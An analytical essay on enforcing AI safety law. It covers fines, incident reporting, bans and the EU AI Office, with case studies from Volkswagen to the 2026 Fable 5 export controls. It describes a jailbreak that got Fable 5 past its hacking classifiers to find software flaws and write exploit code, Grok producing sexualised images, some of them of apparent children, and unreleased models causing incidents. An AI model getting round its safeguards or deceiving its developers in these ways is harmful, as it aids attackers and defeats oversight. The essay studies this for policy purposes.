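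Personal liability can deter managers even when the company has nothing left to lose. US courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison over its emissions fraud, for 40 months and seven years. Since the Enron scandal, chief executives of listed US companies have had to certify their financial reports, and they can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. A similar law could require an AI company's chief executive to certify that it had run the required safety tests. The person who signs has to have the power to delay a release, or companies will give the job to a junior employee. However, prison costs the public money, as Becker notes, whereas a fine brings money in.

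### Paper mills and Volkswagen

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported their discharges every month, and just over 2% broke their limits in an average month. After a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about 64% in the following year and remained about 27% lower in the year after that. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine.

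The size of the fine mattered less than whether there was one at all, since a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about a further 1%. This is consistent with mills learning how willing their regulator was to punish anyone. Size can still matter, though, and Shimshack and Ward cite research by Stafford in which violations of hazardous-waste rules fell after the maximum penalty rose.

Regulators did not choose whom to fine at random, so the estimates depend on how well the study accounted for other differences between mills and over time. A mill may also gain far less from polluting a little too much for a month than a frontier developer gains from an early release. Still, the study is a good reason for an AI regulator not to rely on warning letters, and there are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about the first fine.

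A law that allows large fines can fail to deter companies if regulators have never imposed them, as Volkswagen's case shows. From 2009 to 2015, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that reduced the emissions controls outside the laboratory. The law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars that regulators identified first. In 2016, while defending its delay in warning investors, Volkswagen pointed out that the largest previous fine for a carmaker under the same law was $100 million, about $91 per car. At that rate, the fine for all 590,000 cars would have been about $54 million.

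Detection also seemed unlikely. Official laboratory tests missed the software for years, and the cheating became known only after university researchers working for a small non-profit measured the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. Including buybacks, repairs and settlements, the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion worldwide. A penalty that large might have deterred the company in 2009 if its managers had expected it.

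German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018. Of this, €5 million was the legal maximum for the offence, and the other €995 million was meant to remove the company's gain. Taking back the gain is a useful way round a low cap, and prosecutors don't need to know the amount in advance. But it is not enough by itself, because if regulators catch one offender in five and take back only what it gained, breaking the rule is still profitable on average.

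Volkswagen's punishment may not have deterred every other manufacturer. The engine maker Cummins later agreed to pay $1.675 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, over US allegations that it had put illegal software in 630,000 pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019. Some of those trucks went on sale after Volkswagen pleaded guilty. One case can't show how many companies the penalty did deter, because companies that obey the law aren't prosecuted.

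### Fines that companies have not yet paid

EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and regulators have imposed some large ones. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of its revenue in the previous year. The Irish regulator supervises many of the biggest American technology companies because their European headquarters are there.

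By late 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Companies have challenged most of the large fines, and they don't have to pay until a court confirms the penalty. A €225 million fine imposed on Meta's WhatsApp in 2021 was still in the courts four years later.

Companies may still pay much of the money, but delay weakens a fine. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $1 billion fine paid after five years costs it about $620 million in today's terms. To deter as much as an immediate $1 billion fine, the delayed fine would have to be about $1.6 billion. A legislature could avoid this by charging interest or by making companies deposit the fine while they appeal. We can learn little from the Irish figures about whether companies now handle personal data more carefully. They may do so to avoid bad publicity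 or a ban on using the data.

### A model in which fines always work

Fines large enough to deter might still have unwanted effects on the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing companies that use its technology, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots.

The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. The accident cost per unit sold is *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* is the cost when *n* is 1, and β measures how quickly the cost falls as *n* grows. If β is 0.5, for example, a company needs four times as much data to halve its accident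 cost per unit.

Without regulation, the provider may spend too little on safety, because its fees don't fully reflect the benefit to its customers. If auditors enforce a minimum level of safety for its AI model, it spends more. Its customers may respond by cutting their own safety spending, but in the economic model, total safety spending never falls. Larger fines for accidents also increase safety spending, because they raise *b*. But both policies reduce profits, and very strict rules could make the provider leave the market. Subsidies for safety training avoid that problem but cost the government money.

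Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with reliable audits and sufficiently large fines. Becker's condition is therefore already met, so the model can't show how large a fine needs to be. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, so its reassuring result about total spending applies to frequent, minor errors such as bad advice from a chatbot. That result also depends on how one models the market. Tsoy treats the competing companies as identical and assumes that AI does not let one of them drive out the rest. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which Tsoy mentions, weak safety rules could make things worse.

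### Fines and hidden incidents

Larger fines also give companies more reason to hide their mistakes. A regulator that never hears about small failures may miss the chance to prevent a large one. Aviation regulators have dealt with this by protecting people who report their own errors.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines.

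The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The FAA normally does not fine or suspend someone who reports a violation within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

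The FAA generally waives the fine if an airline discloses an unintentional violation before the agency discovers it, stops it immediately and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let it keep flying them, and they made about 1,450 more flights. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. An AI regulator that offered similar protection would need someone other than the official who received the report to check that the company had fixed the problem.

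A regulator can also encourage developers to report their own violations without giving up the fine. Shimshack and Ward cite a proof of this by Louis Kaplow and Shavell. In the example of the developer that skips its tests, staying silent carries a 20% chance of a $1 billion fine, which costs $200 million on average. If the law charges a developer that confesses slightly less than $200 million, confessing is cheaper. The expected penalty for skipping the tests hardly changes, so it deters almost as well as before, and the regulator learns about the violation.

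Paper mill employees faced a harsher penalty for dishonesty, because they could go to prison for deliberately falsifying a pollution report. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported higher pollution when an inspector was present, which suggests that most also reported honestly at other times.

The three state AI laws include some of these ideas. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, so a developer can inform the state without informing its rivals. California and Illinois also forbid developers to punish employees who report violations, but protect only those whose jobs involve managing the risk of serious incidents. None of the laws guarantees a lower fine for a developer that reports its own violation, and the maximum fine for hiding an incident starts at $1 million. A developer that expected a report to delay a $200 million product would have good reason not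 to file it.

The laws also don't require most near misses to be reported. In all three, the theft of a frontier model's parameters counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. The California committee's analysis shows that amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. An exception covers models that deceive their own developers in ways that substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. A rule that required reports only after injuries would not have made United report its crew's narrow escape in 1974.

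## Removing an unsafe system or its maker from the market

A fine leaves the product on sale. If criminals are using a model to break into hospital computers, a regulator that can only fine the developer may spend years on the investigation and appeals while the break-ins continue. Excluding the model from the market might stop the break-ins the same day, but it also takes the model away from customers who have done nothing wrong.

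### Six forms of exclusion

The mildest form of exclusion affects a product that nobody has bought yet. The most severe can cover everything a company makes.

| Form | Who can order it | How fast it acts | Cost to bystanders | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused approval | A regulator or certifier, before sale | At once | Customers wait for something they wanted, but nobody loses a product they rely on | The maker fixes the fault and applies again |
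| Restriction to vetted users | A regulator, or the developer at a government's request | Days | Everyone off the list waits, while rivals on it get a head start | The government agrees to a wider release |
| Suspension | A regulator | Hours or days | Customers lose a product they have built into their work | The maker corrects the fault and the regulator checks |
| Recall | A regulator or the maker | Hours for a model on the developer's servers, years for goods in people's homes | Owners have to return, repair or replace what they bought | The maker has dealt with the units it can find |
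| Blocking by network operators | A communications regulator or a court, through internet providers | Hours or days | Everyone in the country loses the service, including for harmless uses | The company makes changes or promises them |
| Bar on public contracts | A purchasing agency, or a government for all its agencies | Often months or years after the misconduct | Agencies lose a supplier | The company signs an agreement, or the bar expires |

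Suspension and recall differ less for AI than for household goods. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can end new sales and existing use at the same time by switching the model off, whereas Gree's recalled dehumidifiers stayed in basements.

The EU's AI Act lets national authorities order high-risk systems off the market once the duties for those systems apply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses.

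A bar on public contracts comes last because it can cover the whole company, including its safe products. A developer with few government customers might still prefer it to a week's suspension. Governments also ban imports from whole countries, but those bans depend on a product's origin, not its safety.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they used it to get the model to identify several software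 flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national used either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

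Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to search their software for anything that used the two models, including tools that automatically used the newest version. Customers could keep working by switching to another model, but they might first have to test it and check it against their data rules and their promises to clients.

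The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed vetted users to use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the government withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

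By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. DW reported that the letter lifting the controls linked the decision to such commitments, including one to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

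### The government's reasons and the company's objections

Officials feared that hostile users could reach Mythos 5's hacking abilities through Fable 5. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave full access to those abilities. They also said that Anthropic had not taken the government's request for a fix seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

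Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes another official, who gave Axios a different reason. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. No change to Fable 5 could have met that condition.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

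Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It found in tests that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The government did not restrict any of these models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. It added that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

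Anthropic had an interest in reaching these conclusions, but it says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the experts Kessler cited thought well of the safeguards the department had judged inadequate. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to assess Amazon's paper, wrote that the researchers had asked the model to fix flawed code, which is what defenders do every day. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* also describes an open letter in which more than 100 security professionals warned that the controls took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

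According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, some critics blamed Anthropic, which had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. One of them, the security researcher Peter Girnus, said that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. An essay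 for the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, but the government withdrew the order within weeks.

On the published evidence, the jailbreak did not make Fable 5 more dangerous than models that stayed on sale. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret, and officials who have to act within hours will sometimes be wrong. But the government gave outsiders no way to tell whether its emergency action was justified.

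### Voluntary testing and the licensing argument

Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a ban. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing AI models.

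David Sacks, an adviser to the president, pushed for that last clause and for the 30-day limit, while others in the administration wanted compulsory testing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days, and that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long a model can be restricted to trusted partners. A developer and the government could therefore agree to keep a model from the public indefinitely.

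OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but two weeks after the ban on Fable 5, it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary framework into a licensing system. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat the request as mandatory. The think tank leans left, but the libertarian Cato Institute published much the same argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick strengthened the argument by writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5,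 as CyberScoop reported. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the order.

However, no law requires a developer to ask permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, which would hardly be a concern under a true licensing system. A company that refused could also challenge export controls in court and might well win. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company about to do so has a strong reason to settle quickly, even if its legal case is good.

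The United States therefore had something close to a permission requirement, but no public rules for obtaining permission. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that even the administration did not seem to know what developers had to do to satisfy it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the White House finished the framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October. Londoño's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), written for Cato, concludes that this arrangement may be worse than the system for approving drugs, which Cato also dislikes. Regulators who refuse a drug follow a procedure set by Congress and tie their decision to specific risks, whereas a developer whose model the White House dislikes has to negotiate in private.

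### Blocking ChatGPT and Grok

Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. On 31 March, its data protection authority announced an order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users itself, so network operators did not have to block the service.

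In April the authority published conditions with deadlines. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after explaining more clearly what data it trained on, giving Europeans a form to object to this use, and asking Italian users to confirm their age. These changes were real but fairly easy to make. The harder question, whether OpenAI could lawfully train on people's data without their consent, was still unresolved when the service came back.

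The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how Italy's ban on ChatGPT harmed bystanders, in this case programmers. Compared with programmers in other European countries, the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. It then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that hide a user's location. The ban therefore did less harm than it first seemed to, partly because people evaded it.

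In January 2026 three governments in South-East Asia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after, and the Philippines followed within the week. On 14 January X announced that it would stop the Grok account on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after X described its new safeguards in a letter, but kept the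 right to block Grok again.

X made its main change within four days of the first block, but the blocks don't fully explain X's response. Britain's communications regulator had opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and other governments were threatening action. The first restriction also came before any country had blocked the service. The changes also did not fully work. Reuters reporters who tested the separate Grok chatbot in late January found that it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

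In all of these cases, the company changed something within a month, much sooner than regulators usually collect large fines. It generally changed what the government had complained about most visibly. Governments that lift a ban based on a promise, as Indonesia did, need to test the product again afterwards.

### Ships that cannot leave port

Maritime authorities in Europe and Canada exclude unsafe ships under a 1982 agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. When a foreign ship docks, inspectors can board it and check its structure, safety equipment and crew. If it is clearly unsafe, they detain it until the owner has made repairs. They carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and in 2024 about 4%, or around 700, ended in a detention.

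Repeated detentions lead to a ban from every port in the region. A ship that sails under a flag with a poor safety record is banned after its third detention in three years, and one under a flag with a middling record after its third in two years. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve. A third lasts at least two years and can become permanent. The authorities ban no more than a few dozen ships in a typical year.

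An owner can work out in advance how close a ship is to a ban, because the rules and the inspection results are public. Inspectors also check ships with bad records more often, about every six months for the riskiest compared with every two or three years for the safest. Owners can appeal against a detention, but the ship stays in port during the appeal. Under EU law an owner can also claim compensation for an unjustified detention, but must prove that it was unjustified.

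Inspections seem to make ships safer. Pierre Cariou and colleagues studied inspections in Sweden and found that a ship had 63% fewer faults at its next inspection. Some of this drop may be chance, since a ship that did unusually badly once would probably do better the next time. Owners can evade the system by registering a ship under another flag or moving it to a region with weaker inspections.

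There are thousands of ships, so inspectors can compare each one with many others, whereas only a handful of companies make frontier models. Penalties that escalate with the number of failures could still work for AI. A law might bar a developer from the market for three months if it fails three safety inspections in two years. Officials would then have less room to favour or punish particular developers, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a failure.

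### BP's fifteen months without new contracts

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. BP, which operated the well, remained eligible for federal contracts for more than two years afterward. In November 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes and to pay $4 billion. Two weeks later the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts, citing a lack of business integrity.

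The suspension also kept BP from obtaining new offshore drilling leases from the government. Existing contracts and leases continued, so the Pentagon, which bought a lot of fuel from BP, did not have to find another supplier immediately. This avoided disruption for others but also reduced the pressure on BP. The company's fuel sales to the military were roughly $1 billion a year, out of total revenue of more than $370 billion.

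BP sued in 2013, and the agency lifted the suspension in March 2014, after more than fifteen months. In return, BP accepted five years of supervision, during which an independent auditor approved by the agency would report every year on whether BP kept its promises on safety, ethics and management. Within a week BP bid for new leases in the Gulf and made the highest offer for 24 of them.

The suspension came too late to help stop the spill. It mainly allowed the government to put an outside auditor in the company for five years, which BP accepted because it wanted the leases. An agency that buys a lot of AI could likewise use a suspension to make a developer accept a certifier with more access than the company would otherwise allow.

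### When customers depend on the system

The threat of a ban deters a developer only if the developer believes officials would order one. Suppose switching off a popular model costs its customers $50 million a day and the developer needs 18 days to fix it, for a total of $900 million. If officials think there is a 1% chance that the model would cause a disaster during those 18 days, the damage would have to exceed $90 billion to justify the ban. But if customers can switch to an older model that gives them 90% of the value, the ban costs them only $90 million and the threshold falls to $9 billion.

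The recent bans caused relatively little disruption. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could return to Opus 4.8. People in Indonesia who lost Grok could use another chatbot, and BP kept its existing contracts. None of these cases shows that a government would switch off a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year. Even with aircraft, the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after China and the EU had done so.

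Governments can make a ban more credible by making it less disruptive. They could require hospitals, banks and other essential services to keep a second model ready, preferably from another company, and to test the switch once or twice a year. They could also require developers to keep the previous version of a model running for some months after a new release. Regulators can also ban only part of a product, such as the ability to edit photographs of real people, or stop the developer from taking new customers, as in BP's case. Acting before release is the least disruptive, because nobody depends on the model yet. This is the best argument for some form of compulsory testing, whatever one thinks of the White House's version.

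### Political use of the power to exclude

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when it lost access to the market. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which kept defence contractors from using its models in government work. These measures barred Anthropic from public contracts over its terms of sale, without any finding that its product was unsafe. Kahn reported that some observers saw the export controls that followed in June as a further attempt to punish the company.

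We can't tell from the outside whether they were right. The administration also restricted OpenAI, though less severely, despite having better relations with it. It gave Fable 5 back after less than three weeks, which would be surprising if it had aimed to ruin Anthropic. But doubt about its motives has already done some damage, because every developer now has a reason to stay on good terms with the president as well as to make its models safe.

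The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could abuse the power by secretly giving one political party early access to the best models before an election and refusing the other, since nobody has published the criteria for trusted partners. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the ban showed foreign customers that the United States can cut off American models at any time, for reasons it need not disclose.

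Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that same month for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism, as Rozenshtein pointed out in the legal publication Lawfare. Requiring an independent assessment first would make an arbitrary ban harder, but a thorough assessment takes weeks or months, which is too long in some emergencies. A better rule might let officials block a model at once, with the order expiring after, say, fourteen days unless the government published its reasons and an independent assessor or a court agreed with them. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It sees the FRONTIER bill, which includes emergency orders, as an early attempt at such a law.

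Having to pay compensation for an unjustified ban, as in the ports, would give officials a reason to check their evidence. If the Commerce Department had faced that prospect, it might have tested Amazon's technique on other models before sending the letter. But compensation for a model with millions of users could be so large that officials would be afraid to act even when they should. A cap would reduce that risk.

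### Models that stay inside the company

Market exclusion does not restrict a model that its developer never sells. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

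Anthropic's reply is right, because an internal model can still do harm. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Thieves could also steal an internal model's parameters. And a company might use the model to build its successor, with fewer outsiders able to notice a problem.

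If developers face government tests and the risk of a sudden ban only when they sell a model, some will sell fewer models and keep more for internal use. They would lose revenue, but perhaps not all of it. Some people Mills interviewed would keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer their abilities through particular products, for example in science or mathematics. A regulator could still ban those products, though it might know little about the model behind them.

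The June executive order has the same gap. Its testing period comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so if a company shares the model with nobody, the government has no release to review. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, urged the NSA to consider internal models when it decides which ones to cover, because developers use their most capable models internally first, often long before release. The export controls on Mythos 5 did restrict its use within Anthropic, but only by foreign employees, and only until 26 June. American employees could keep using the model, though a user's citizenship has little to do with whether an internal model is safe.

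To regulate internal use, a government needs rules that apply when a company trains or runs a model, whether or not it sells the model. If certifiers assessed whole organisations as well as products, regulators could act on their findings by fining a company or, in a serious case, ordering it to stop running a model.

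## Moving from warnings to fines to exclusion

A regime needs several sanctions of different severity, because companies can safely ignore an agency that only sends warning letters, and an agency that can only ban products will let most violations pass. Officials also need to know when to move from one sanction to the next.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of how to escalate sanctions. It arranges an agency's sanctions in a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, an official explains the problem and tries to persuade the company to fix it. If that fails, the agency sends a formal warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes. At the top two levels, it suspends the company's licence and then revokes it. If the company starts to cooperate, the agency moves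 back down.

Agencies try persuasion first because it costs little and because many companies break rules by mistake. A manager who meant to comply and gets fined anyway may be less willing to tell inspectors about the next problem. But some companies comply only when breaking the rules would cost them more than following them. An agency can't tell in advance which companies these are, so it starts with persuasion and watches how each one responds.

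Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the threat of a severe sanction makes milder ones work. A company that believes the agency would suspend its licence will usually comply after a warning or a fine, so the agency rarely has to suspend anyone. Shimshack and Ward's finding that paper mills responded to fines but not to warnings alone is consistent with this.

Sanctions between a warning and exclusion also matter. Suppose an agency can only send a developer a warning letter or switch off its model, and the developer files an incident report three weeks late. The agency won't switch off a model that hospitals use because of a late report, so the developer can ignore the letter. A moderate fine is a penalty the agency would actually use.

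Gradual escalation takes time, which an agency may not have. If a model is already helping someone make a weapon, officials should start with one of the most severe penalties. Braithwaite presumes that regulators should try persuasion first, but lets serious danger override that presumption. An agency needs to decide beforehand what counts as serious, because companies will dispute it during an emergency.

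Under a predictable pyramid, a developer may know that its first offence will bring only a warning, so it expects no fine for that offence, however large the fine for the second. This is tolerable for a late report but not for skipped safety tests, where one violation could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The law should therefore allow a large fine for a deliberate first offence.

### One developer, three instruments

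The developer in the earlier example has $5 billion in yearly revenue and can gain $200 million by skipping safety tests. The law caps its fine at $150 million, and the regulator has a 20% chance of detecting the violation. Compulsory audits would raise that chance to 50%. The regulator also suspends the model for 90 days in 30% of the cases it detects. Ninety days of the developer's revenue is about $1.23 billion.

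If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine, *s* the chance that a detected violation leads to suspension and *L* the cost of a suspension, then

expected penalty = *p* × (*F* + *s* × *L*).

| Instruments | Calculation, in $ million | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine alone | 0.2 × 150 | $30 million |
| Fine and audits | 0.5 × 150 | $75 million |
| Fine and suspension | 0.2 × (150 + 0.3 × 1,233) | About $104 million |
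| Fine, audits and suspension | 0.5 × (150 + 0.3 × 1,233) | About $260 million |

Only the full combination raises the expected penalty above the $200 million gain, as Becker's condition requires. Audits alone add $45 million to the expected penalty and suspension alone adds $74 million, but together they add $230 million because an audit makes every sanction more likely, including the most expensive one.

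The example overstates the cost of a suspension because it treats lost revenue as lost profit. A developer saves on computing while its model is off, and some customers will wait and buy later. If the developer loses only half of the missing revenue, the expected penalty under all three instruments together falls to about $167 million, and skipping the tests becomes profitable again. The combination deters this developer only if a suspension costs it at least 68 cents for each dollar of missing revenue. Some suspensions will cost more than that, since customers who switch to a rival may not come back.

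If a suspension costs only half the missing revenue, the regulator could compensate by ordering suspensions in at least 41% of detected cases instead of 30%. Good audits would also help, because an official can defend a suspension in court much more easily with a certifier's report describing skipped tests than with a newspaper article.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU built something like an enforcement pyramid for developers of general-purpose models, separate from its conformity assessment of high-risk systems. These developers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until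 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

The Commission can take five kinds of action:

1. **Dialogue.** Officials discuss a developer's practices with its staff. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks the AI Office's first tool of choice.
2. **Information requests.** The AI Office can demand technical documents, test results and summaries of training data.
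3. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or a panel of scientists raises an alert, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code.
4. **Ordered measures.** The Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a particular risk.
5. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The Commission can require the developer to limit sales of the model or take it off the EU market.

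Fines can accompany any of the formal steps. The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies this maximum to developers that withhold documents, give misleading answers, refuse access, ignore an ordered measure or break their main duties. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

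A developer can also offer to change its practices, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case, much as it does in competition cases. This could be quicker than a fine that the developer challenges in court for years, but it could also let a developer avoid punishment for a first violation by promising not to repeat it.

These powers come without a certifier. Most of the leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. Christoph notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust, while companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information. But signing doesn't show that a developer does what it promised. Several European civil-society groups complained in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The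 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

The EU has fines and a possible suspension but no compulsory audit, so the chance of detecting violations depends mostly on the AI Office's own staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the letter's signatories, that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

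### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went to such developers and that those with the most capable models got extra questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. These channels might reveal problems that developers leave out of their answers.

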